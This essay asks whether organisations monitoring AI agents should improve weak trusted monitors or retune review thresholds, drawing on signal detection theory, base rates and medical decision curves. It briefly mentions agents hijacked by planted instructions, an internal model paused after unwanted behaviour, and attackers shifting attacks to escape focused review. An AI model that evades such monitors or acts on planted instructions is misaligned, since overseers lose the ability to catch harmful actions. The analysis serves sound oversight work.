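# Better Weak Monitors or Better Operating Points: Where to Invest When Attacks Are Rare

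## The choice, and the terms needed to state it

Organisations that use AI agents for work on software, email or files often run a second AI system, called a monitor, to look for harmful behaviour. The monitor gives each action a suspicion score, and people read some of the highest-scoring actions. A monitor is trusted if its operators do not suspect it of working against them, and weak if its scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones poorly. Many trusted monitors are weak because the models that operators have least reason to suspect tend to be smaller or older. An attack here means a deliberately harmful action that the monitor is meant to catch.

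Suppose such an organisation has a little more money, or one engineer free for a few months. The overseer could change the score at which the monitor raises a flag, which costs almost nothing. It could pay people to read more flagged actions. Or it could improve the monitor itself, with better training data or a larger model, so that attacks stand out more from ordinary work. Which option helps most depends on how rare attacks are, and people have poor intuitions about rare events.

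The choice is much older than AI agents. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, treated cancer diagnosis, luggage screening, tax audits and the search for cracks in aircraft wings as one kind of problem, a yes-or-no decision based on ambiguous evidence. Better evidence improves these decisions because it reduces the overlap between cases with the condition and cases without it. Decisions also improve when the amount of evidence required for a "yes" suits how common the condition is and how serious each kind of error is. Swets and colleagues considered this second approach less obvious, and knew of few attempts to evaluate methods for it.

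### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 100 are attacks. The base rate, the share of actions that are attacks, is 1 in 10,000. The company's staff can review 10,000 actions a month, so its audit budget, the share of actions that people can review, is 1%.

The monitor's scores for harmless actions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Its scores for attacks follow a normal distribution of the same width, shifted up by one standard deviation. The size of that shift, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of discrimination, which is how well the scores separate attacks from harmless actions. At d′ = 0, the two distributions coincide and the score carries no information. At d′ = 1, the company's case, the average attack scores higher than 84% of harmless actions. The other 16% amount to nearly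 160,000 harmless actions a month.

The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags an action. Each threshold produces a recall, the share of attacks that the monitor flags (sensitivity, in medicine), and a false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags. Measure scores in standard deviations from the harmless average, write t for the threshold, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then

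recall = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

The pair is called an operating point. Here are five that the company's monitor can reach.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Actions flagged a month | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.8% | about 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9.2% | about 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 26% | about 50,000 | 26 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 39% | about 100,000 | 39 |
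| 0.50 | 31% | 69% | about 309,000 | 69 |

Plotting every such pair, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, gives the monitor's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing. It climbs steeply, then flattens, and ends in the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything. Random scores would give a straight diagonal between those corners, and a perfect monitor would go straight up the left side and then along the top. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless action. It is 0.5 for random scores, 1 for perfect ones, and Φ(d′/√2) = 0.76 for the company's monitor. Most of that area lies at false positive rates that would produce more flags than the company can review.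 It can review only 10,000 of a million actions, so it has to work in the leftmost hundredth of the graph.

Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve without changing the curve. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on any probability of cancer above 5% might find 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of the women who have none. Acting on anything above 2% might find 95% and alarm 50%. Under the bell-curve assumption, we can compare the skill behind these two pairs by computing d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate), where z is the inverse of Φ. The pairs give 1.68 and 1.64, so they lie on practically the same curve, and the more lenient radiologist is no better at telling cancer from its absence.

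Better discrimination raises the ROC curve itself. In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists rated each mammogram on a checklist of features and received a computed probability of cancer before giving their own judgement. The area under their curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false positive rate of 20%, they could find 80% of cancers instead of 67%. Alternatively, they could still find 67% and cut the false positive rate from 20% to 8%. The choice of threshold determines whether the improvement is used to find more cancers, reduce false positives, or do some of both.

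### What is left to tune when the budget is fixed

The review budget determines the threshold, so the company has less choice than the table suggests. Its staff can review 10,000 actions, and so far they have no reason to read a less suspicious action before a more suspicious one. They should therefore read the 10,000 actions with the highest scores, which puts the threshold at 2.33.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reason similarly about monitors for AI misuse. They use the threshold to match the number of flags to what human reviewers can handle, and they report recall with the false positive rate capped at 10%. At that rate, the company would have to read about 100,000 actions a month, ten times what its staff can manage. Its monitor would score 39% recall on such a test but only 9% in use.

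"Tuning" covers three acts. One is correcting a threshold that does not match the budget. If the company's threshold were set at 3, the monitor would flag about 1,350 actions a month, about two of them attacks, and the reviewers would be idle for most of the month. If the threshold were far too low, flags would pile up and the reviewers would read whichever ones they happened to reach. Swets and colleagues describe a real case of such neglect. Manufacturers chose the cut-offs of early HIV tests to suit the screening of donated blood, and the cut-offs stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. The same cut-offs were also used across groups whose estimated infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000, although the best threshold depends heavily on the base rate.

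The company can also divide the same budget differently. It might spend more of its reviews on agents that can reach customer data and fewer on agents that format documents, with a separate threshold for each group. Finally, it can change the size of the budget. More reviewers allow a lower threshold, which moves the operating point up the curve. Correcting and dividing take little beyond some analysis, but enlarging the budget costs wages every month, so only some kinds of tuning are cheap.

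Comparing any of this with a better monitor requires a common scale. Net benefit is the value of the attacks caught minus the cost of the reviews, in one unit:

net benefit = V × (attacks flagged) × (reviewer catch rate) − c × (reviews)

Here V is the value of catching one attack and c is the cost of one review. The reviewer catch rate is the chance that a person who reviews a flagged attack recognises it. We assume it is 1 for now, which is generous because reviewers miss some attacks. The company then catches about 9 attacks a month, compared with 1 if it read 10,000 actions at random. Its reviewing pays for itself if V is more than about 1,080 times c, which is £5,400 at £5 a review. The company can then judge each possible investment by how much net benefit it adds per pound spent.

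### Why nearly every flag is a false alarm

Nine attacks among 10,000 flags is fewer than 1 in 1,000. The monitor's weakness is only part of the reason. By Bayes' theorem,

odds that a flagged action is an attack = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

Before a flag, the odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 9.2. An attack is still very unlikely after a flag, with odds of about 1 to 1,087.

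People commit the base-rate fallacy when they forget the first term on the right and judge a flag by the quality of the test alone. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains this with a medical example that has the same base rate as the company's. A disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test for it gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

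A low share of true flags is a poor guide to where the company should spend its money. Its false positive rate is already 1%, like that of the medical test. A monitor with 99% recall at the same rate would catch 99 attacks a month instead of 9, but about 99 flags in every 100 would still be false. With 10,000 reviews and only 100 attacks, no monitor can find more than one attack per 100 reviews. The current monitor finds about one per 1,100. The ratio of reviews to attacks accounts for a factor of 100, and the monitor's weakness accounts for a further factor of about 11.

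Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, set the standard that an efficient psychological test must allow more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. The company's monitor falls far short of this standard. Declaring every action harmless would produce 100 errors a month, while treating each flag as a verdict would produce about 10,080, made up of some 9,990 harmless actions flagged and 91 attacks missed. But a flag is only a request for review, and a missed attack may do far more harm than a wasted review. Counting correct decisions gives both errors equal weight, so the comparison has to use net benefit.

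Axelsson applied the arithmetic to intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins to computer systems. The example is a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, grouped in tens to make 100,000 events, of which 2 are intrusions. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Recall affects this share much less. At the 1 in 100,000 rate, lowering recall from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's usefulness more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

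That conclusion depends on the belief that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon ignore them all. Axelsson could cite research on operators in places like power stations and paper mills, but no experiments in computer security. A company that pays reviewers to read a fixed number of flags can accept a much lower share of true ones, provided the reviewers stay alert.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors built for AI agents. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested several that look for agents hijacked by instructions planted in the material they read. One had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, clearly better than the company's 0.76. Its recall was 77% and its false positive rate 19%. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it would still raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and with attacks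 in 0.1% of sessions, only 1 alert in 250 would be true. If those rates held at 1 attack in 10,000, about 1 alert in 2,500 would be true, a smaller share than the company gets from its weaker monitor, because the better detector is at a much more lenient point on its curve. It would catch far more attacks, but someone would have to read 192,000 flags in every million actions.

Published test results seldom show this, because the tests contain so many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as predictive monitors, assumed a lower base rate of 8%, which is still 800 times the company's. Even at that rate, it found no model with an acceptable balance of misses and false alarms.

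### How rare attacks are in practice

The rate of one attack in 10,000 actions is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. It had monitored tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of everything an agent saw and did during a task. The monitoring had produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate testing, and none at the highest severity. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, and the rate per action would be even lower because a trajectory usually contains many actions.

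These alert counts are an uncertain guide to the number of attacks. They omit any attacks the monitor missed, and they include agents that worked around a restriction just to finish a task. OpenAI said it had found no real case of sabotage or scheming. The monitor was also not a weak one, since it was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. Still, it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories without raising a single alert at the highest level, which would be very unlikely for a monitor that strong if the true rate of attacks in such a setting were anywhere near the 16% or more found in test sets.

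The base rate can also change from one generation of agents to the next, so an estimate made on one may be badly wrong for its successor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that an internal model trained for long tasks behaved in unwanted ways that earlier evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access to it.

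## What a better threshold is worth

Reading the 10,000 highest-scoring actions makes sense if the company pays its reviewers anyway and has nothing else for them to do. If they could do other useful work, each review has a cost, and reading fewer may be better. Suppose a review costs £5 and catching an attack is worth £5,000, as much as 1,000 reviews cost. That is just below the break-even value of about 1,080 reviews, so the company loses a little money at its current threshold. It can find out whether another threshold would do better by calculating the best one.

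### The slope rule

Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, and keep V and c for the value of a catch and the cost of a review. For each action monitored,

net benefit = (V − c) × π × R − c × (1 − π) × F

Lowering the threshold raises both R and F. It pays as long as the extra attacks bring in more than the extra false alarms cost, and it stops paying at the point where

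slope of the ROC curve = [(1 − π) ÷ π] × [c ÷ (V − c)]

The slope is the rise in recall per unit rise in the false positive rate. The right side, κ, is the odds against an attack multiplied by the ratio of the cost of a review to the net value of a catch. An ROC curve is usually steepest near its bottom left corner, so rare attacks or expensive reviews move the best operating point towards that corner. If reviewers recognise only a share r of the attacks they read, rV replaces V.

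Swets and colleagues credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 in work on detecting electronic signals. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, applied it to medical imaging and added the fixed cost of running the test. This cost does not change the best operating point, but it does affect whether the test is worth running.

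For two bell curves of equal width, the slope at threshold t is the height of the attack curve divided by the height of the harmless curve, which equals exp(d′t − d′²/2). Setting this equal to κ and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

t* = d′/2 + ln(κ)/d′

*Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* used the slope rule with bell curves in this way to find the best cut-off for liver stiffness in each of six scenarios.

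The company's κ is 9,999 × 1/999, or almost exactly 10. With d′ = 1, the best threshold is 0.5 + 2.30 = 2.80, compared with the current 2.33. The table gives the net benefit in units of the cost of one review.

| Share flagged | Actions flagged a month | Attacks among them | Chance that the least suspicious flag is an attack | Net benefit a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 750 | +830 |
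| 0.25% (best) | 2,530 | 3.6 | 1 in 1,000 | +1,035 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 5.7 | 1 in 1,250 | +750 |
| 1% (current) | 10,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 1,610 | −770 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 26 | 1 in 3,180 | −24,100 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 39 | 1 in 4,580 | −61,100 |

At the current threshold, reviewing the average flag brings in almost as much as it costs. But the least suspicious flags have only a 1 in 1,610 chance of being attacks, and reviewing them loses money on average. At the best threshold, the expected value of reviewing the least suspicious flag equals the cost of the review. So the company should use its whole budget only if catching an attack is worth at least the cost of 1,610 reviews, or about £8,050.

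The gain from retuning depends heavily on where the company starts. A company flagging 1% would gain about 1,800 review-costs a month, or £9,000, by moving to the best threshold. A company flagging 10% would gain about 62,000. If the second company instead improved its monitor to d′ = 1.5 and kept flagging 10%, it would flag 59 attacks rather than 39, which gains about 19,700. That is about a third of the gain from correcting the threshold, and the company would still be losing about 41,400 a month.

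Starting from 1% flagged, the same improvement in the monitor is instead worth about six times as much as retuning. Retuning the improved monitor would then add little. With d′ = 1.5, its best threshold is 2.29, where it flags 1.1% of actions. Moving to that threshold would add about 35 review-costs to a net benefit of about 10,400, and would take slightly more reviews than the budget allows.

### Net benefit and decision curves in medicine

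Doctors face a similar choice when a model estimates a patient's risk and they must decide whether to treat. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, start from the profit P of treating someone who has the disease and the loss L of treating someone who does not. A doctor should treat when the expected profit exceeds the expected loss, which happens when the patient's risk is above

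threshold probability = L ÷ (L + P)

For the company, L is c and P is V − c, so the threshold probability is c/V, or 1 in 1,000. Flagging every action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack is equivalent to the slope rule and gives the same threshold of 2.80.

Vickers and Elkin built a method called decision curve analysis on this in 2006. It measures net benefit in true positives per patient:

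net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × threshold probability ÷ (1 − threshold probability)

In these units, the company's best net benefit of 1,035 review-costs equals about 1.04 catches per million actions. Doctors and patients disagree about how bad an unnecessary treatment is compared with a missed disease, so a decision curve shows net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities. It also shows the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one, because a model that does worse than either is not worth using.

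Rousson and Zumbrunn drew such curves for 4,658 people in a long-running American heart study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model that used only cholesterol beat both simple policies at threshold probabilities from about 15% to 35%. A model with six variables, including age, sex and blood pressure, beat them from about 15% to 50%. So better discrimination raised the net benefit and also made the model useful to people who weighed the two errors quite differently.

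Reviewing everything would lose the company the cost of 900,000 reviews a month, so the baseline for judging a threshold is reviewing nothing. *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats treating no one exactly when the share of true cases among those it flags exceeds the threshold probability, which here is 0.1%. At the company's current threshold, 0.092% of flags are attacks, so it does slightly worse than reviewing nothing. At the best threshold, 0.14% are. A threshold can pass this test without being the best one. If the company flagged 0.5% of actions, about 0.115% of flags would be attacks, which is enough to pass, but the company would still gain by not reviewing the least suspicious half of them.

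### Flat near the best threshold, steep far from it

The table also shows that the company needn't find the best threshold exactly. Anywhere between 0.1% and 0.5% flagged, a fivefold range, it keeps at least 72% of the best net benefit. At the best threshold, a small move changes the value of catches and the cost of reviews by equal amounts, so only second-order losses remain. For an error of Δ standard deviations, the loss is roughly

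½ × c × (number of harmless actions) × φ(t*) × d′ × Δ²

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For the company this comes to 3,920 × Δ² review-costs. An error of a tenth of a standard deviation costs about 39, or 4% of the net benefit.

Decision theorists call this a flat maximum. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, remarked that researchers had rediscovered it, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times. They were concerned with experiments that pay people to detect faint signals. If a badly placed threshold barely lowers people's earnings, they can't learn from the payments where to place it. For a task where signals were present in half the trials and each correct answer earned a cent, they calculated that a threshold one standard deviation off would reduce earnings by about 10% or less, whatever the d′.

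I would not apply that 10% figure to monitoring. At d′ = 1, the best threshold in such a task gives 69% correct answers, and one that is a standard deviation off gives 62%. That is a loss of about 10%, but guessing alone would get 50% right, so the worse threshold loses more than a third of the improvement over guessing. For the company, the baseline is zero, the net benefit of reviewing nothing. If its threshold were one standard deviation too low, its net benefit would fall from +1,035 to about −14,600. Winterfeldt and Edwards themselves noted that losses grow when base rates are extreme or the stakes are large.

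The losses are also lopsided. The company can lose at most 1,035 by setting the threshold too high, because at worst it reviews nothing and catches nothing. As the threshold falls, it reaches scores that are more common among harmless actions, so the number of flags rises faster. When the threshold is about half a standard deviation too low, 1% of actions are flagged and the true loss is double what the formula for small errors predicts. When 10% are flagged, the true loss is nearly seven times the prediction.

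### How thresholds end up far off

Errors that large do happen. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s that took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using eddy currents. Their false positive rates ran from zero to almost 100%. The technicians also differed in skill from base to base, but a spread that wide means nobody was controlling the threshold.

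Standard formulas can also produce a poor threshold. Many medical researchers choose the cut-off that maximises Youden's index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. The maximum lies where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. For the company's monitor that is a threshold of 0.5, which would flag about 309,000 actions a month and lose about 239,000 review-costs. As *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out, the index implicitly makes an assumption about costs that changes with the base rate. At 1 attack in 10,000, using it means assuming that a catch is worth 10,000 reviews. Maximising the share of correct decisions sets the threshold too high instead. It requires a slope of 9,999 and a threshold of 9.7, at which the monitor would in effect never flag anything.

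A company that uses the right formula still has to estimate V, the value of a catch, which is probably the input it knows least about. Doubling V lowers the best threshold by about ln(2)/d′ standard deviations. That is 0.69 for the company's monitor but only 0.23 for one with d′ = 3, so an error in V moves the threshold more when the monitor is weak. If the company thinks a catch is worth 2,000 reviews when it is really worth 1,000, it would want to flag 1.7% of actions, and its net benefit would be about −4,100. If it guessed 500 instead, it would flag only about 235 actions, and its net benefit would be about 390.

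A fixed budget limits the damage from overestimating the value of a catch, since the company can't review more than 10,000 actions, but it doesn't protect against underestimating it. Suppose the company does 2,530 reviews because it thinks a catch is worth 1,000 reviews. If a catch is actually worth 5,000, the company nets about 15,300 review-costs a month, compared with about 36,200 if it had used the whole budget. When the value of a catch is very uncertain but could be high, filling the budget looks to me like the safer mistake. At worst, it loses about 1,800 review-costs a month if the value is 1,000, and it gains over 20,000 if the value is 5,000.

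### Scores that misstate the risk

Many monitors report a probability rather than a bare score. Such a monitor is calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the actions to which it gives a probability of 1% are attacks. A company needs calibration if it flags every action above a stated probability, but not if it reads the 10,000 highest-scoring actions, because then only the order of the scores matters.

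Rare attacks make bad calibration likely. Suppose a developer calibrates the company's monitor on a test set in which 16% of samples are attacks, the lowest share in the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited. The monitor would then assign a probability of about 66% to an action whose true chance of being an attack is 1 in 1,000. To correct this, the company would have to divide the reported odds by about 1,900, and that figure depends on a base rate the company may not know well.

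Hoessly explains that when a model overstates risk, low-risk cases cross the threshold and dilute the flagged group, which can make acting on the flags worse than doing nothing. This is most likely when the threshold probability is above the base rate. When a model understates risk, true cases drop out of the flagged group, which can make acting on the flags worse than treating everyone. This is most likely when the threshold probability is below the base rate. The company's threshold probability is ten times its base rate, so overstated risks are the greater danger.

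Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, propose a way to choose a threshold when the direction of calibration errors is unknown. They choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the largest loss, compared with the best threshold in hindsight, that any calibration error up to a given size could cause. In their example, a treatment is worth giving at any risk above 5%, and a patient has a predicted risk of 4%. Treating can still make sense, because withholding treatment does great harm if the prediction is too low, while treating does little harm if it is too high. Their rule shifts the threshold towards the less harmful mistake when the difference in harm is large enough, and they found natural cases in data on brain injuries where this improved decisions.

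The approach works badly for something as rare as the company's attacks. If the monitor's probabilities could be wrong by one percentage point, any action might have a 1% risk, ten times the level that justifies a review. Guarding against the worst case would then mean reviewing all million actions. But the company knows that only about 1 action in 10,000 is an attack, so the probabilities can't all be too low by that much. Rothblum and Yona deliberately left such knowledge out of their rule because they wanted a threshold that works for any population.

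Random variation in a threshold can also make a monitor look less accurate than it is. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that it can make a true d′ of 2.0 look like 1.4, while reducing earnings by less than 10% in their simple task. A company that saw only the flags might conclude that it needed a better monitor, when a steadier threshold would recover the difference.

### Dividing the budget by risk

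So far the company has applied one threshold to everything its agents do. Suppose that agents with access to customer data account for 100,000 of the million actions and 90 of the 100 attacks. Suppose too that the monitor separates attacks from harmless actions equally well for these agents and for the rest. The table compares four ways of allocating the same 10,000 reviews.

| How the company picks its 10,000 reviews | Attacks among them | Net benefit a month |
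|---|---|---|
| At random from all actions | 1 | −9,000 |
| Highest scores among all actions | 9.2 | −770 |
| At random from the high-risk group | 9 | −1,000 |
| Highest scores in the high-risk group | 35 | +25,000 |

Knowing which group an action belongs to helps about as much here as the monitor itself. Using the group and the monitor together flags about 35 attacks, almost four times as many as using either alone, because the base rate is nine times higher in the high-risk group and the monitor's scores still help within that group.

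The best division gives each review to the action where the chance of an attack times the value of catching it is highest. Here, that leaves no reviews for the other 900,000 actions. One of them would have to score about 5.7 standard deviations above the harmless average before reviewing it was worth more than reviewing the last action read in the high-risk group. This assumes that the attacks stay where they are, but an attacker who knew of the policy could move them.

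Concentrating reviews on the high-risk group also changes how many the company should do. With a single threshold, the best number was only about 2,530 a month, a quarter of its budget. In the high-risk group alone, the best threshold is 0.61, which would take about 27,300 reviews and raise the net benefit from about 25,000 to 31,500. The company should therefore decide how to divide reviews among the groups before hiring or releasing reviewers.

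The company may also misestimate how many attacks fall in the high-risk tenth of its actions. If that group contained only 10 of the 100 attacks, putting all the reviews there would flag about 4 attacks instead of 9. Concentrating the reviews helps if the group contains more than about 24 attacks, so an estimate of 90 leaves plenty of room for error.

When attacks in different groups do different amounts of harm, the company has to convert them to one unit before comparing them. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual medical formula counts each true positive as 1, whatever the treatment achieves. If enrolling a patient in a lifestyle programme does half as much good as prescribing statins, we have to halve the programme's net benefit before adding the two. Likewise, a company that gave equal credit for stopping the theft of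 a customer database and the spoiling of a spreadsheet would spend too many reviews on spreadsheets.

Dividing the budget could be a form of tuning or a way to improve discrimination. Swets and colleagues treat the neglected HIV cut-offs as a tuning problem. If the costs of errors stayed the same, the best slope would range from about 3,000 among low-risk blood donors to nearly 1 among visitors to methadone clinics, with no change to the test.

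Metz and colleagues take a different view, giving prior information its own ROC curve. Flagging everything in the company's high-risk group would catch 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, while the monitor catches only 39% at that rate. Adding the group's log odds to the monitor's evidence produces a score with a higher ROC curve, which is by definition better discrimination. When 1% of all actions are flagged, the combined score catches as many attacks as a single monitor with a d′ of about 1.9 would.

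Both descriptions are correct, but for a budget decision I would count separate thresholds as tuning, because they cost about as much. The company needs an estimate of where attacks occur and a threshold for each group, but it doesn't have to change the monitor. The second description matters when buying a better monitor, because a new one might score well on mixed data mostly by learning which agents handle customer data. A company that already divides its reviews by group would gain little from that.

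Metz and colleagues avoid the mistake by comparing the best result using the prior information alone with the best result using both that information and the test. With only the group labels, the company's best policy is to review nothing, since even in the high-risk group just 0.09% of actions are attacks. Adding the existing monitor brings the net benefit to about 25,000 within the current budget. Without the group labels, the same monitor was worth 1,035 at best.

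Developers can also build a score for a particular operating point. Chi and Birbil (2026) object in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* that the area under the ROC curve ignores the threshold people will use. They train simple points-based scores to maximise net benefit at thresholds chosen in advance. On eight public datasets and a large set of credit records, their scores were competitive with those from standard methods, and sometimes better. For the company, this would mean training the monitor to rank the most suspicious 1% of actions well, even if it ranked the rest less accurately.

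## What a better monitor is worth

Moving the threshold or dividing the budget doesn't improve the monitor itself. The value of a better monitor depends on how the company pays for reviews. If it employs people to read a fixed 10,000 actions a month, a better monitor changes which actions they read. If it buys reviews one at a time, a better monitor also changes how many are worth buying. When the monitor is weak, the value of improving it differs greatly between these two arrangements. In both cases, we assume the company uses a single threshold for all its agents.

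### When the number of reviews is fixed

Recall is 1 − Φ(t − d′), which equals Φ(d′ − t). Only the gap between d′ and the threshold matters, so raising d′ by some amount Δ increases recall exactly as much as lowering the threshold by Δ. A lower threshold, however, produces more flags. To match the better monitor, the company would have to multiply its audit budget by

[1 − Φ(t − Δ)] ÷ [1 − Φ(t)]

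This is the number of reviews that a given gain in discrimination can replace. The calculation uses the false positive rate as the share of actions flagged, which is accurate enough when attacks are this rare.

| Audit budget | Raising d′ by 0.1 is worth | Raising d′ by 0.5 is worth | Raising d′ by 1 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times the reviews | 2.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 1% | 1.3 times | 3.4 times | 9.2 times |
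| 0.1% | 1.4 times | 4.8 times | 18 times |

A given improvement in the monitor replaces a larger percentage increase in the review budget when the budget is small. A small budget requires a high threshold, and a bell curve thins out proportionally faster far from its centre, so lowering a high threshold slightly increases the number of harmless actions flagged by a larger percentage. Doubling a 1% budget raises recall as much as increasing d′ by 0.27, while doubling a 10% budget raises it as much as increasing d′ by 0.44.

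A small audit budget favours a better monitor over more reviews, but rare attacks don't by themselves, because the formula includes neither the base rate nor the current d′. If attacks became ten times rarer, both options would catch a tenth as many, and the exchange rate would stay the same.

A high exchange rate doesn't mean a large gain, though. At a 0.1% budget, raising d′ from 1 to 1.5 increases the attacks flagged from 1.8 to 5.6 a month. At a 10% budget, the same improvement adds about 20 a month, but the company could catch as many more by roughly doubling its reviews.

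At the company's 1% budget, doubling the audits would flag about 15 attacks a month instead of 9, while raising d′ to 1.5 would flag about 20 with no extra reviews. To flag 20 with the old monitor, the company would need 33,900 reviews. This puts two limits on what it should pay for the upgrade:

monthly price < V × (extra attacks caught)

monthly price < c × (extra reviews that would catch as many)

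If catching an attack is worth £5,000 and a review costs £5, the 11 more attacks the upgrade catches are worth about £56,000. Getting the same gain from 23,900 more reviews would cost about £120,000. The company should therefore pay at most £56,000 a month for the upgrade. The cost of the reviews would set the limit only if a catch were worth more than the cost of about 2,100 reviews.

A monitor reads all of the million actions each month, so a larger model adds to the cost of every one. £56,000 spread over a million actions is 5.6 pence each. If the larger model adds more than that to the cost of reading an action, the company should keep the old one. Doubling the audits is more clearly not worth the money, since it would cost £50,000 and catch attacks worth about £27,000.

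### When every review has to pay for itself

Now suppose the company can buy as many or as few reviews as it likes, and it sets the best threshold for whichever monitor it has. A catch is still worth 1,000 reviews.

| d′ | Best number of reviews a month | Attacks among them | Net benefit a month, in review-costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fewer than 1 | almost none | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2,530 | 3.6 | 1,035 |
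| 1.5 | 11,200 | 22 | 10,400 |
| 2 | 15,800 | 44 | 28,200 |
| 2.5 | 15,000 | 63 | 47,900 |
| 3 | 11,700 | 77 | 65,000 |
| 4 | 5,100 | 92 | 87,200 |

The step from 0.5 to 1 adds about 1,000 review-costs, the next half-unit adds 9,400, and the step from 2 to 2.5 adds 19,700, the most of any. After that the gains shrink, because there are fewer attacks left to catch. For a small improvement,

gain per unit of d′ = (V − c) × (number of attacks) × φ(d′ − t*)

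where φ is again the height of the standard bell curve and t* the best threshold. The gain is largest when t* equals d′, so that the company flags exactly half of all attacks. By the slope rule, that happens at d′ = √(2 ln κ), which is 2.15 for the company.

As the monitor improves, the number of reviews worth paying for rises until d′ reaches the same value, 2.15. Beyond that, the company can catch more attacks with fewer reviews. So a company with a weak monitor shouldn't expect an upgrade to save on reviewers. If d′ rose from 1 to 1.5, the company would want more than four times as many reviews.

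With reviews priced this way, the base rate does affect the choice. If attacks were ten times rarer, at 1 in 100,000, the monitor with d′ = 2 would be worth about 480 review-costs a month, a fall of 98%. The monitor with d′ = 1 would be worth only 0.04 review-costs a month, so the company would lose almost nothing by switching it off. The most valuable improvement would start at a higher d′, around 3.

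### Why the first improvements can be worth nothing

A monitor with d′ = 0.5 is worth only about 30 pence a month, even though its area under the ROC curve is 0.64, clearly better than chance. An action is worth reading only if its score raises the chance of an attack tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. With this monitor, the score must be 4.86 standard deviations above the average for harmless actions. Fewer than one action a month scores that high, so in practice the company reviews nothing, just as it would without a monitor.

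Doctors have a matching rule for when to test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two threshold probabilities for a doctor who can treat, test first, or do neither. Below the "testing" threshold, the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat even after a negative result. The test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, because outside that range the result wouldn't change what the doctor does.

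Let T be the cost of the test, including any risk. With P and L again standing for the profit and loss from treatment, and R and F for the test's recall and false positive rate,

testing threshold = (L × F + T) ÷ (P × R + L × F)

For the company, treating means reviewing. If the monitor is free to run and its threshold is 2.80, it is useful when the chance of an attack is between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 970. The company should review nothing when the chance is lower and everything when it is higher. A monitor with d′ = 2 at its own best threshold is useful over a wider range, from 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 570.

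Running costs narrow these ranges. At the company's base rate, its current monitor is worth running only if it costs less than about half a penny per action.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the problem extends well beyond yes-or-no tests, and gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extended the theorem and explained the reasoning. Someone with no information takes the same action whatever signal arrives, so it doesn't matter to them if a little information makes some signals slightly more likely and others slightly less. They may also adjust the action a little in response to the signal, but the action was already the best available, so a small adjustment gains almost nothing.

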